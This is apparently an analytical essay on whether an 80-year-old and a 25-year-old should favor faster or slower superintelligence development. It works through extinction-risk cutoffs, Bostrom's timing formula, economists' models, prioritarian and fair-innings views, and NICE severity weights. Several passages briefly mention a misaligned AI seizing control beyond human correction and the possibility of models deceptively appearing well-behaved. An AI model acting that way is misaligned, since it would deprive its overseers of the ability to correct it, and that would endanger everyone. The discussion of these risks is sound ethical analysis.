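# Fair innings, age-weighting and the pace of AI: whose years count when speed carries a risk of extinction

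## Why age matters to the choice between faster AI and lower extinction risk

People of different ages have different stakes in how fast artificial intelligence develops. Suppose superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, can arrive soon with a higher chance of killing everyone, or later, after more safety work, with a lower chance. If it goes well, it might cure most diseases and even reverse aging. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects it could, and his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) imagines medicine that returns the old and sick to youthful health. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would do this. A 25-year-old can probably wait for the safer version, but an 80-year-old may not live to see it.

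Extinction risk here means the chance that AI kills everyone. The mathematician Gowers (2026) points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that lowering this risk by even 0.1 percent would save more than eight million lives in expectation, meaning on average across the possible outcomes.

### What each stands to gain and lose

Life expectancy at a given age is the average number of years that people of that age have left. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which applies US death rates from 2023, lists 52 years for a man of 25 and eight and a half for a man of 80. The mortality hazard, which is the yearly chance of dying at a given age, is 0.16 percent for the younger man and 5.6 percent for the older one, or 35 times as high.

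Hazards build up over time, though a little more slowly than simple addition suggests, because only survivors face the next period's danger. Economists use the same arithmetic for AI catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a 1 percent monthly hazard, which comes to about 11 percent over a year.

Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, and that ten years of safety work would cut this to 5 percent. Both figures are invented. "Launch" here means a single moment when the AI goes into use and either succeeds or kills everyone. This is a simplification, since the real process would probably be gradual.

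| | Man, 25 | Woman, 25 | Man, 80 | Woman, 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average years left without AI | 52.1 | 56.9 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| Chance of dying within a year | 0.16% | 0.06% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Chance of living ten more years | 98% | 99% | 38% | 47% |
| Chance of surviving a launch today (20% risk) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of reaching and surviving a launch in ten years (5% risk) | 93% | 94% | 36% | 45% |

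The young do better by waiting, while the old do much worse. The difference also shows in their risk cutoffs, the highest chance of extinction at which going ahead is still better than waiting the ten years. If all that matters is living to see a successful launch, the cutoff is about 7 percent for the 25-year-old man and about 64 percent for the 80-year-old man.

That second number is startling, and it leans on two assumptions that may well be wrong.

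The case for hurrying at 80 depends partly on AI medicine being good enough to give an 80-year-old many more years. If he waits, he still lives, on average, about seven of the ten years of delay. If a successful launch would leave him with fewer than about 16 years of further life, he too does better to wait, even with today's risk at 20 percent. The medicine also has to reach him in time. Bostrom notes that new treatments have to get through clinical trials and then spread, and he does not expect AI just short of superintelligence to lower death rates quickly. If anything like that held after a launch, some 80-year-olds would die waiting for the cure anyway.

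The other assumption is the length of the delay. Ten years is far longer than most delays people in the industry now propose. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued for a much shorter slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and also that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Over a two-year delay, about 11 percent of 80-year-old men would die, compared with a third of 1 percent of 25-year-old men. With the risk after the delay still assumed to be 5 percent, the older man's cutoff drops from 64 percent to about 16 percent and the younger man's is about 5 percent, so they still disagree, but over a much narrower range of risks.

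They might not disagree. In a scenario that Gan calibrates to other forecasters' judgments, delaying development by at most a year and putting spare computing power into safety research leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Catastrophe here means humans permanently losing control of AI, which would not necessarily kill everyone. But if those were extinction risks, the 80-year-old man should wait too, since he has a 94 percent chance of living through the year. This result depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

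How fast to develop AI is still undecided. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at the two companies were debating whether to release their strongest future models, or even to train new ones. The same month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause but proposed legislation to limit the speed of development.

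### Terms for comparing lives

Counting years treats a year in bed with severe pain as equal to a year of good health. Health economists correct for this with the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which multiplies each year of life by a score for how good it is. Ten years at a score of 0.7 make seven QALYs. This matters here because AI might improve life as well as lengthen it. Bostrom considers a case in which life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. The 80-year-old man in the example would then need only about eight further years, instead of 16, for an immediate launch to be the better bet.

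So far we have counted only the interests of people now alive, which is called a person-affecting view. On that view, if everyone dies in 2030, a woman who would have been born in 2060 is not one of the victims, because she never exists. If we count future generations too, age hardly affects the choice. The gap between 52 years and eight and a half is tiny compared with all the lives that extinction would prevent, so lowering the risk is better almost regardless of what the old lose by waiting.

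Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the other for later work. He doesn't quite endorse the view, and in the discussion under the paper's forum version he described it as possibly "a component in a more plausible complex view". It seems right to approach the debate about age in the same way. Age matters to the extent that the interests of existing people deserve some separate weight, and most people would give them some.

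Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose a poor man and a rich man would benefit equally from a hundred dollars, perhaps because the rich man is out of cash and needs a taxi home. A prioritarian would still give the money to the poor man. Someone can accept this view without accepting the familiar claim that the poor usually get more use out of a dollar, and vice versa.

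It is obvious who is worse off when people differ in money, but not when they differ in age. An 80-year-old has less life ahead than a 25-year-old, who has had less life so far. Two prioritarians who disagree only about which of these makes a person badly off can reach opposite conclusions about how fast AI should be developed.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The table above begins to answer the question of how much risk it is in an older person's own interest to accept. The question also fits Bostrom's main analogy, in which a patient with severe heart disease is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation now or wait for a better surgeon. The answer depends on the odds, how much the patient stands to gain and how the patient feels about taking risks.

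Older people may prefer a slower pace than their own life expectancy would suggest, because they care about younger relatives. Gowers asks whether he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face if he believed there was a 30 percent chance of AI killing everyone within five years and he was making no great effort to reduce it. Young people also have parents and grandparents they would like to save, which may lead them to prefer a faster pace. Bostrom guesses that the two effects roughly cancel.

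Launching AI now at a 40 percent risk of extinction, rather than in ten years at 5 percent, could be a good bet for a man of 80 and a terrible one for a man of 25. Life tables can't settle how society should weigh their interests against each other. Most of the disagreement about age is over whether to count each person equally, add up the years of life at stake, or give one of them priority.

Whether anyone may impose the risk is a separate question from how to count the years gained or lost. A policy could come out ahead on every way of adding up years even if no company or government had the right to choose it for the rest of the world. The surgery analogy doesn't help with this question, because a heart patient who agrees to an operation risks only his own life, while launching superintelligence risks everyone's, including the lives of people who have refused.

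The three are distinct in practice. Someone can grant that an 80-year-old has good selfish reasons to want AI soon and still think those reasons should carry little or no weight in policy. Bostrom similarly says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Where the arguments come from, and the five main views

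Few people have written directly about age and the timing of AI. Bostrom's working paper is the main treatment, but it covers age only in a few pages near the end, after a series of models in which everyone faces the same average hazard. In *Full speed ahead*, one of the replies to the paper, Häggström reports that its conclusion shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading voice on extinction risk.

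Much of the argument about whose years should count was developed to decide how hospitals and health budgets should share out scarce treatment. It applies imperfectly to AI, because a patient who is denied a scarce drug is left with the illness he already had, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence would kill healthy people with decades to live. The health economists were not writing about superintelligence, and their work does not imply a position on it.

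Five views cover most of the ground.

The simplest approach counts every remaining year of life equally. The young then have more to lose from extinction, but if success would give everybody centuries, a difference of a few decades matters little. Bostrom's simplest models work this way, and the economist Jones (2024) reaches a related result with a different model in *The AI Dilemma*. According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones finds that the prospect of much longer lives makes even cautious people far more willing to accept extinction risk.

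A prioritarian may instead hold that those with the least time left come first, which favors faster AI. On this view, being close to death is a misfortune that gives the 80-year-old a stronger claim than the 25-year-old, much as an emergency ward sees a patient who may die tonight before one who may die next year.

The fair innings view, which comes from health care, holds that society owes everyone a normal span of life, so people who have not had one take priority over people who have. The philosopher John Harris discussed the idea in the 1980s, and *Intergenerational Equity*, by the economist Williams (1997), set it out as a principle for health spending. The paper argues that we see a death at 25 very differently from a death at 85, and that a person who has passed the normal span is "living on borrowed time". Applied to AI, the view would instead usually favor caution, because most 25-year-olds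 in rich countries will live a normal span of seventy years if nothing goes badly wrong.

Age-weighting values a year of life according to the age at which someone lives it. A year at 30 might count for more than a year at 80, say because 30-year-olds are more often raising children or supporting parents. The implications for AI are less clear than they seem, because if medicine could give an 80-year-old the body and responsibilities of a 30-year-old, we would have to decide which of the two ages to use for the weighting.

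The last view is that no age group may impose a risk of death on another for its own benefit, whatever the total benefits and harms, so the 80-year-old's interest in faster AI cannot justify risking the 25-year-old's life. The hardest problem for this view is that delay also leads to deaths, mostly among old people, and those who would die waiting have not agreed to that either.

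## The view that every remaining year of life counts the same

The simplest of these views counts a year of life the same regardless of who lives it or how old they are. The choice of how fast to develop AI then depends on the total years that people now alive can expect to live under each policy. This kind of sum underlies most versions of the case for speed, the argument that earlier AI saves enough lives and brings enough growth to justify some added extinction risk.

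The case for speed is stronger than it may sound. Bostrom starts from the 170,000 people who die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from aging and disease. If superintelligence could cure what kills them, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. Never building it would leave everyone now alive to die at about the usual age, and leave the world exposed to wars and engineered pandemics that a well-behaved superintelligence might help prevent. The danger and the medical promise are also linked to some extent, because an AI that could invent a way to kill everyone could probably invent a lot of medicine too. Häggström finds arguments for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances, but someone can make this one out of concern for human life.

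Published estimates of how much extinction risk is worth accepting range from about 0.001 percent to 97 percent. That range exaggerates how much the underlying models differ about AI. They differ mainly in their assumptions about whether a successful launch makes people live longer or only makes them richer, how much extra money is worth to people who already have some, and whether the alternative to launching now is launching later or never.

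### Why longer lives count for more than higher incomes

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers a planner who adds up everyone's well-being and must decide whether to accept a one-time chance that AI kills everybody. Without AI, incomes grow by 2 percent a year and everyone has a 1 percent chance of dying each year, which makes life expectancy 100 years. With AI, incomes grow by 10 percent a year if humanity survives.

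The risk cutoff depends heavily on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra money loses its value. At a risk aversion of 2, someone who becomes twice as rich gets a quarter as much benefit from another dollar, and the cutoff is 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average, the cutoff rises to 29 percent.

Higher income justifies little extinction risk in this model because well-being has a ceiling. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000, or six times the $40,000 an average person consumes in a year. If we score a year at today's American income as 6, a risk aversion of 2 puts the ceiling at 7. Infinite wealth would therefore make a year of life only one-sixth better, and ordinary growth would bring some of that improvement anyway. So even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would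 justify a risk of only 7.1 percent. The model has no such ceiling for extra years of life. Halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26 percent with no change in growth, and raising growth to 10 percent as well would add only three percentage points.

These numbers change a lot if the benefit of extra money falls more slowly as people get richer. With risk aversion close to 1, the cutoff is 35 percent without longer lives and 57 percent with them. Jones finds this setting unappealing because at 1 or below, the planner would take any gamble short of certain extinction for infinite wealth. Jones also notes that poorer people would accept more risk than richer ones, since extra money helps them more.

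In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) treat much faster growth as the only benefit of a successful launch, leaving out longer lives. They discount the future at 3 percent a year, counting each year's well-being 3 percent less than the previous year's. With AI-driven growth of 30 percent, their planner would accept a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction at a risk aversion of 1, 0.28 percent at 1.5, and about 0.001 percent at 2. (One sentence in the paper gives the middle figure as 0.0028 percent, but the table gives 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent.) They prefer a risk aversion above 1 and conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety.

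At the same risk aversion, Jones's model gives 4.9 percent and Growiec and Prettner's similar model gives 0.001 percent, even though the second assumes faster growth. Most of the gap comes from how well off people are to begin with. Working back from Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs, today's consumption in their model must be about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth nothing. In Jones's model it is only seven times that level. People who start at 47,000 times that level already have almost all the wellbeing that consumption can give them, so more money does practically nothing for them and almost no risk is worth taking. Jones's starting point is easier to defend because it comes from estimates of what a year of life is worth. Still, both models suggest that higher incomes alone justify at most a few percent of risk unless people value extra money more than most economists assume,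 so the case for speed depends on medical advances.

Two features of Jones's model matter for age. Everyone faces the same chance of dying, so a 25-year-old is no different from an 80-year-old. The planner must choose between using AI and never using it, though Jones acknowledges that waiting until the risk is lower might be better.

The second feature explains a surprising result about future generations. Giving them more weight normally favors caution, and it does in Jones's model as long as AI doesn't lengthen life. If AI brings only infinite wealth, the extra weight lowers the cutoff from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the cutoff from 30 percent to 91 percent, because future people would live longer too. This is a reason to launch eventually, but not to hurry. People born in 2200 would get the longer lives whether the launch came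 in 2030 or 2050, so they would much prefer the safer date.

### Launching now, later or never

Bostrom begins with the same choice between now and never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine after a successful launch kept everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching would then give people more years on average at any risk of extinction below about 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years.

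Age hardly affects the cutoff. It is 96 percent for someone with 55 years left, about the average for Americans aged 25, and 99 percent for someone with nine years left, about the average at 80. Age matters much more if the medicine adds fewer years. Bostrom works out a case in which AI adds only 20 years to the average life, which lowers the cutoff from 97 percent to 33 percent. With the same 20 years added, the cutoff is 27 percent for the younger person and 69 percent for the older one.

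Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the expected share of people who die. If the 97 percent figure is read that way, a simple sum of years makes it right to kill 97 people out of every hundred so that the other three can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept this, even among people who would take a very large gamble with their own lives. Jones's planner also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though Jones notes that many people feel the two are different.

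Few people who want to slow AI down want to give it up forever, so Bostrom's second model is more useful. It allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Each extra month of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die during that month who would have lived through a successful launch. At first the gain in safety may outweigh these deaths. As the risk falls, there is less left to remove, and at some point the deaths outweigh the gain.

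Bostrom's rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

where m0 is the mortality hazard before launch, m1 is the hazard after it, and r is the rate at which safety work cuts the risk. With 40 years left on average, m0 is 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. With 1,400 years, m1 is about 0.07 percent. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and shrinks by a tenth every year, which makes r about 0.105. The formula gives 18.6 percent, and the risk gets down to that level in about eight months.

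A higher m0 means launching at a higher risk, which formalizes the idea that people who may die soon should be in more of a hurry. The best wait is longest when r, the rate of safety progress, is intermediate. If safety work achieves nothing, waiting is pointless, and Bostrom's average person should launch at once even at a 95 percent risk. If safety work is very fast, a short wait is enough. In an intermediate case, where an initial risk of 50 percent falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years.

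At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years of life with AI are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years without AI are worth about 18. Life with AI is then worth less than twice as much as life without it, rather than 35 times as much, and the wait before launch grows from eight months to 2.6 years. Yet if life after launch is also twice as good as life now, Bostrom's average person should launch immediately, because someone who discounts the future doesn't want to put off the better life.

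People may also care less about their 900th year than about their 40th. Bostrom allows for this with a curve based on health economists' estimates of how people value longer lives. When he combines it with the discounting and the better life after launch, the best wait is 1.1 years instead of none. The curve is fairly gentle. Someone who followed it would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, but would accept if the chance of winning were above about 60 percent. I think few people would take that bet, and the estimates come from people choosing between lives of ordinary length, so the public may well be more cautious than the curve implies.

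### The best wait at 25 and at 80

Bostrom doesn't work out the rule's results for each age, so the figures below are new calculations based on his assumptions. As before, the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth every year.

The quick method is to replace his 1/40 with a hazard that fits each age. The 25-year-old, with 55 years remaining, has a hazard of 1/55 and should launch once the risk falls to 14 percent, after about 3.3 years. The 80-year-old, with nine years remaining, has a hazard of 1/9 and should accept any risk up to 51 percent, and so should launch at once.

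On these figures the two are only about three years apart and seem close enough to compromise, but the quick method greatly overstates young people's risk of dying. A constant hazard of 1/55 means a 1.8 percent chance of dying every year from the age of 25, while the real figure for an American man of that age is 0.16 percent. This gets the average length of life right but puts many of the deaths decades too early.

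Real death rates start low and climb with age. The same rule still works if m0 is the person's death rate at launch, so we can follow the 25-year-old forward until the two sides of the rule are equal. After 20 years of waiting, the extinction risk is down to 2.4 percent and falling by only about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Launching is then worthwhile if the person's yearly chance of dying is above roughly 0.34 percent, a level American men reach in their early forties. The best wait is about 19 years for a 25-year-old man and about 22 for a woman of the same age, whose death rate is lower.

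The wait is so long because a 25-year-old has almost nothing to gain from the medicine at first. Bostrom puts the yearly chance of death for healthy people aged 20 to 25 at 0.05 to 0.08 percent, which is also the level he assumes superintelligence would achieve for everyone. AI offers them protection from aging, which they won't need for decades. The man's chance of reaching the launch and surviving it is about 85 percent if he waits 3.3 years and about 93 percent if he waits 19.

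At 80, real death rates make less difference. The man's hazard is 5.6 percent and the woman's is 4.1 percent, both well below 1/9. They should still launch at once, but their cutoffs drop to about 35 percent and 28 percent. Real death rates have a much larger effect on the age at which an immediate launch becomes the better choice. With constant hazards, it is better for anyone with fewer than about 37 years left, which includes American men in their early forties. With real death rates, it becomes better for men in their early seventies and for women in their mid-seventies.

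The same correction applies when we add everybody together, as this view requires. A hazard of 2.5 percent would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion, more than three times the real number. In the first year of waiting, the extinction risk falls by two percentage points, which saves 160 million lives in expectation, while 62 million people die. The lives saved and the deaths don't balance until about ten years have passed. So on Bostrom's figures for deaths and safety progress, counting every remaining year equally favors a delay of about a decade, rather than the eight months that his constant hazard gives.

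Other assumptions can shorten the young man's wait considerably.

| Starting from a 20% extinction risk | Constant hazard of 1/40 | Man, 25 | Man, 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk falls by 10% a year | 8 months | about 19 years | no wait |
| Risk falls by 50% a year | 2.6 years | 6 to 7 years | just over a year |
| Risk falls quickly at first, then slowly | 1.3 years | 8 to 10 years | 4 months |
| Risk falls by 10% a year, with 3% discounting and life twice as good after launch | no wait | about 5 years | no wait |

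The third row uses one of Bostrom's more realistic schedules. He expects safety work to go fastest just after a finished system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. Here the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent a year for the following year, then 5 percent and eventually 2 percent. Even the 80-year-old should wait through those first few months.

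The last row may be the most important for the case for speed. A 25-year-old who expects to live another fifty years has little reason to hurry for a longer life, but might hurry for a better one. Under those assumptions, the best delay for everyone together also drops from about ten years to a little over two. The gain in quality of life after a successful launch is therefore at least as important as the gain in length, and even harder to estimate.

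### Whether the treatments would arrive in time

All of these sums have death rates falling on the day of a successful launch, but the fall would come later, because someone has to develop the treatments, test them, manufacture them and get them to patients.

Nobody can observe how quickly a superintelligence would get through these steps, so the best guide is how medicine spreads now. The clinical trials and slow rollout that Bostrom mentions would probably still cause some delay after a launch. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) argues for faster development, but a reply in the discussion below it, apparently from Barnett, gives a similar warning. It says that more medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI machines, because these depended on other industries that didn't exist yet, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. The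 reply predicts that better medical AI alone would not be enough to reverse aging or cure cancer.

Suppose the treatments arrive ten years after the launch. Only 38 percent of 80-year-old men and 47 percent of 80-year-old women live another ten years. If the launch happens today at a 20 percent risk, an 80-year-old man's chance of surviving it and reaching the treatments is about 30 percent, compared with 80 percent if they came immediately. To make the gamble worthwhile, the treatments would have to leave him with about ten years to live at 90, instead of the four he could otherwise expect, which seems a fairly modest demand on a superintelligence. With a lag of twenty years, only about one man in fifty would live to benefit, and each would need to gain about a century.

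A lag between the launch and the treatments makes the old less patient if the eventual gain is large, because it adds to any time they spend waiting for the launch. With a ten-year lag, an 80-year-old man who waits ten years for a safer launch must live to 100 to benefit. His chance of surviving the launch and living that long is about 2 percent, even if the launch risk has fallen to 5 percent by then. The young also become slightly less patient. The 25-year-old's best wait drops from 19 years to about 15, because the treatments need to be ready before he starts to age.

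A long lag weakens the case for launching early for the sake of the old, but it doesn't give them a better option. If treatments take twenty years, almost none of today's 80-year-olds can benefit, whenever the launch happens. Most of the people who would benefit are now in their fifties and sixties, and they can more easily wait a few years for a safer launch.

### Barnett's argument from the interests of the living

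Bostrom stops short of recommending a policy, but Barnett recommends speeding AI up and argues that the interests of people alive today justify it. He sets future generations aside partly because he thinks nobody can predict what a policy will do over billions of years. He also thinks that AI systems that wiped out humanity would probably build a civilization of their own, so the disaster would fall mainly on the eight billion people it killed.

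That leaves a comparison between the people AI might kill and the people it might save. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, arguing that nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die in that decade.

A billion deaths is too high an estimate, since at Bostrom's rate of 170,000 a day, about 620 million people die in a decade from all causes. The lower figure still doesn't justify the ten-year delay, because cutting extinction risk by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. But both of Barnett's examples are easy cases. If each person who dies during a delay would otherwise have gained as many years as everyone else, a one-year delay breaks even when it cuts the risk by about 0.8 percentage points.

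The break-even point is lower if AI would add only 20 years to each life. Those who die waiting are mostly old and would each lose about 20 years, while in an extinction the average person would lose those 20 years plus the 40 they could already expect. The fewer years AI would add, the more the remaining years of the young count in the total. With a gain of 20 years, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by about a quarter of a percentage point.

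The main dispute is whether a real delay would meet either threshold. In Gan's scenario, a delay of at most a year cuts the chance of catastrophe by 67 percentage points, which would easily satisfy Barnett if the catastrophe were extinction. But Barnett believes the risk is already very low and that delay would barely reduce it. He points out that current models have become better at doing what users want and following their safety guidelines, and he sees no evidence that this good behavior is an elaborate deception.

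Good behavior in today's models is only weak evidence that much more capable ones will behave well. Barnett wrote in January 2026, and by November, Mills reported, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether their strongest future models would be safe to release at all. A small reduction in risk is also enough to justify a year's delay, so Barnett has to be quite confident that waiting would achieve less. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and thinks a year of work would remove a fifth of it should favor the delay.

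Barnett's more interesting argument is that technologies become safe through use. Aircraft, cars, elevators and anesthesia improved because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Barnett thinks a halt to AI development would mostly interrupt this process. But the process depends on people surviving the failures. After a plane crash, investigators can study the wreckage and change the design. Growiec and Prettner argue that once a misaligned AI has taken control of important decisions, humans could no longer correct it, so the first attempt has to work.

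Barnett may be right that researchers learn more from real systems than from theory, and Bostrom's schedule for safety work relies on the same assumption. But this mostly supports using weaker systems widely and studying each new one carefully before building the next, and it doesn't support launching the most powerful system sooner. A reader commenting on Barnett's essay made the related point that if society learns to live with a technology as it spreads, very rapid change should make that harder.

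Another reader suggested avoiding the conflict by speeding up specialized tools for biology, such as the protein-folding system AlphaFold, while slowing down general-purpose AI. If this worked, it would help the old enormously. Bostrom imagines a treatment, available within five years and without superintelligence, that cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent. People could then wait 50 years for a safer launch at a smaller risk of death than ten years of waiting carries now. An 80-year-old who lived to receive the treatment could be nearly as patient as a 25-year-old. The person who replied to the reader, apparently Barnett, doubts that specialized tools could do so much. He argues that general-purpose AI agents would do far more for human health, and that the abilities that make them useful also make them dangerous.

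## The view that those with the least time left come first

A simple sum of years gained counts each year equally, whether it goes to an 80-year-old or a 25-year-old. A prioritarian gives more weight to gains for the worse off, and it is natural to think that the person who will die sooner is worse off. If so, older people's interest in an early launch should count for more than it does in the simple sum.

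### Why priority for the worse off shortens the wait

Bostrom's prioritarian argument starts with the people who would want an early launch. The old and the sick have little to lose and may not live to see a safer launch. Poor and miserable people may have decades left, but they would be risking worse lives and could gain more.

The next step in the argument is a value judgment. Economists often evaluate policies with formulas that give extra weight to gains for the worst off. Most people who would want an early launch are badly off in some way, so such a formula makes the best launch date for everyone together earlier than it would be if each person counted equally.

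One possible problem is that poor countries have young populations, and young people usually do better to wait. Bostrom replies that the poor still have less time left on average. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, though the gap in average years left among people already alive is much smaller. The argument also assumes that the poor would share in the benefits, and the paper leaves aside whether countries that lead in AI would gain more than others. If new medicine reached poor countries twenty years late, an early launch would expose their people to the full risk for a much smaller gain.

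So far age matters only because older people tend to be in worse health and closer to death. Bostrom then asks whether the length of someone's life should itself affect how badly off we consider them. His first measure is remaining life years. Other things being equal, a person with fewer years left is worse off, because it is unfortunate to be about to get sick and die. This raises the weight of older people even if they are rich, healthy and happy. (He also considers a person's total years from birth to death, which can give a different ranking.)

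Bostrom rejects the alternative of counting the years people have already had, which would treat the young as worse off. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a therapy would let one of them live to 50. Their claims to the dose seem equal, or perhaps the 20-year-old's is stronger, since he has only ten years left. It seems wrong to say that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has had less life so far.

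This is a good objection to counting only the past, but much weaker support for counting only the future. Both patients will die at 30 without the therapy, so neither ends up with a shorter life than the other. When an 80-year-old and a 25-year-old disagree about AI, the older one has already lived more than three times as long, and we can't tell from the example whether that matters.

We can estimate how much sooner a prioritarian should launch by giving extra weight to the people who would die during a delay, though Bostrom doesn't give a figure himself. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about ten years when everyone counts equally. It drops to between four and five years if those who would die waiting count twice as much as the average person, and to about one year if they count three times as much. Above roughly three and a half times,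 an immediate launch is best. The best delay therefore depends heavily on the weight, and there is no agreed way to choose it.

Priority for those with the least time left can't be absolute. If it were, the interests of people with a few days to live would decide the policy. They would lose very little time in an extinction, so they should accept nearly any risk of one for a small chance of a cure that reached them in time, and everyone else would have to bear that risk too.

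Two smaller considerations pull in different directions. Bostrom points out that giving more weight to what older people want also gives a little more weight to the younger relatives they care about. He also worries that the people who control a launch might always be neither very old nor very sick. They and their successors would then have good personal reasons to wait, and the delay could go on indefinitely. Giving some extra weight to people near death might help to correct for that.

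### Why priority differs from the falling value of extra years

An extra year might be worth more to someone who has two left than to someone who has fifty. This is a claim about the size of the benefit, like the claim that the poor get more use out of a dollar, and McKerlie (1997), in *Priority and Time*, keeps it separate from priority.

The two claims are easy to confuse because both seem to help the old. On the curve Bostrom uses for the falling value of extra years, one more year is worth nearly 60 percent more to someone with nine years left than to someone with 55. But superintelligence might offer centuries. If both people would go on to live 1,400 years, the older one's total gain on the same curve is only about 7 percent larger.

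The two claims also have opposite effects on when to launch. If extra years lose value, the centuries on offer count for less against the ordinary years that people already expect and would be risking, which makes both the young and the old more cautious. Giving priority to those with the least time left makes policy less cautious, because it gives more weight to people in a hurry. Someone who argues for speed because years are precious to those with few left needs the ethical claim about priority, since the claim about how much people benefit from extra years mostly supports waiting.

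### How England's health service decides who is badly off

Health services face a similar question when they decide which treatments to pay for. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) makes these decisions by comparing a treatment's cost with the QALYs it adds. Since 2009, NICE has given extra weight to some patients' QALYs.

Its first rule for doing so came fairly close to putting those with the least time left first. The rule applied to patients expected to live less than two years, and to treatments that would give them at least three more months. Each QALY they gained counted about 1.7 times. A 40-year-old and an 80-year-old who each had a year to live got the same priority.

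But old age alone was almost never enough to qualify. McNamara, Schneider and colleagues (2023) report in *Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy Norms for the English Population* that even the average 99-year-old has slightly more than two years left. The rule helped people dying of a particular disease, many of them middle-aged. OHE, a British health economics research organization, notes that UK surveys typically found no evidence of public support for extra weight at the end of life.

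In 2022 NICE replaced the rule with weights for severity, which it measures in two ways. Wailoo (2024) explains both in *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations*. The absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs that an average person of the patient's age and sex can expect over the rest of their life, minus the number that the patient can expect with the disease and current treatment. The proportional shortfall is the absolute shortfall divided by the average person's expected QALYs.

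For example, suppose a healthy 20-year-old would have 60 more QALYs and a disease cuts this to 25. The absolute shortfall is 35 QALYs and the proportional shortfall is 35/60, or 58 percent.

NICE also discounts future QALYs by 3.5 percent a year, which shrinks the advantage of being young. McNamara and colleagues estimate that the average 20-year-old has about 51 QALYs left and the average 80-year-old about 6.5, a ratio of nearly eight to one. After discounting, the figures are 21.7 and 5.4, a ratio of four to one.

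NICE multiplies a treatment's QALYs by 1.2 if the patients' proportional shortfall is at least 85 percent or their absolute shortfall is at least 12 QALYs. The multiplier rises to 1.7 if the proportional shortfall is at least 95 percent or the absolute shortfall is at least 18 QALYs. NICE uses whichever measure gives the higher weight. With a weight of 1.7, a drug that adds half a QALY counts as adding 0.85, so the health service can justify paying more for it.

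The table compares two patients, aged 20 and 80, in two cases. In the first, a disease takes away 90 percent of the health each could have expected. In the second, it leaves each with one QALY, or a little over a year of life in ordinary health.

| | Patient aged 20 | Patient aged 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected QALYs without the disease | 21.7 | 5.4 |
| **Disease takes 90% of them** | | |
| Absolute shortfall | 19.5 | 4.9 |
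| Proportional shortfall | 90% | 90% |
| NICE weight | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| **Disease leaves one QALY** | | |
| Absolute shortfall | 20.7 | 4.4 |
| Proportional shortfall | 95% | 82% |
| NICE weight | 1.7 | 1 |

Proportional shortfall is neutral on age in the sense that losing nine-tenths of your future counts the same at 20 and at 80. Absolute shortfall favors the young, because they have more to lose. The average 62-year-old has only about 12 discounted QALYs left, so hardly anyone older can qualify on absolute shortfall. (These figures use the scores for quality of life that NICE recommended until August 2026. The new scores give a slightly higher total at 62.)

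In the second case, the two patients have the same amount of time left, in the same health, yet the 80-year-old gets no extra weight. Both of NICE's measures count only future health, and Wailoo says explicitly that past health doesn't count. But they compare each patient's future with what is normal at that age. An 80-year-old who is about to die would lose about four QALYs, while a 20-year-old would lose about 21. So a system that ignores past health can still favor the young if it measures what people stand to lose instead of what they have left.

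The pattern is less regular in real decisions because diseases affect people at different ages. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, examined 555 decisions made between 2009 and 2024. In decisions made before the change, average proportional shortfall was about 55 percent for patients under 40 and peaked soon after 60. In every case with an absolute shortfall above 18 QALYs, the patients' average age was below 20. The proportional measure does help some older people qualify for the 1.2 weight. It makes no difference to that weight for patients under 55, because any who meet its 85 percent threshold would also qualify on absolute shortfall.

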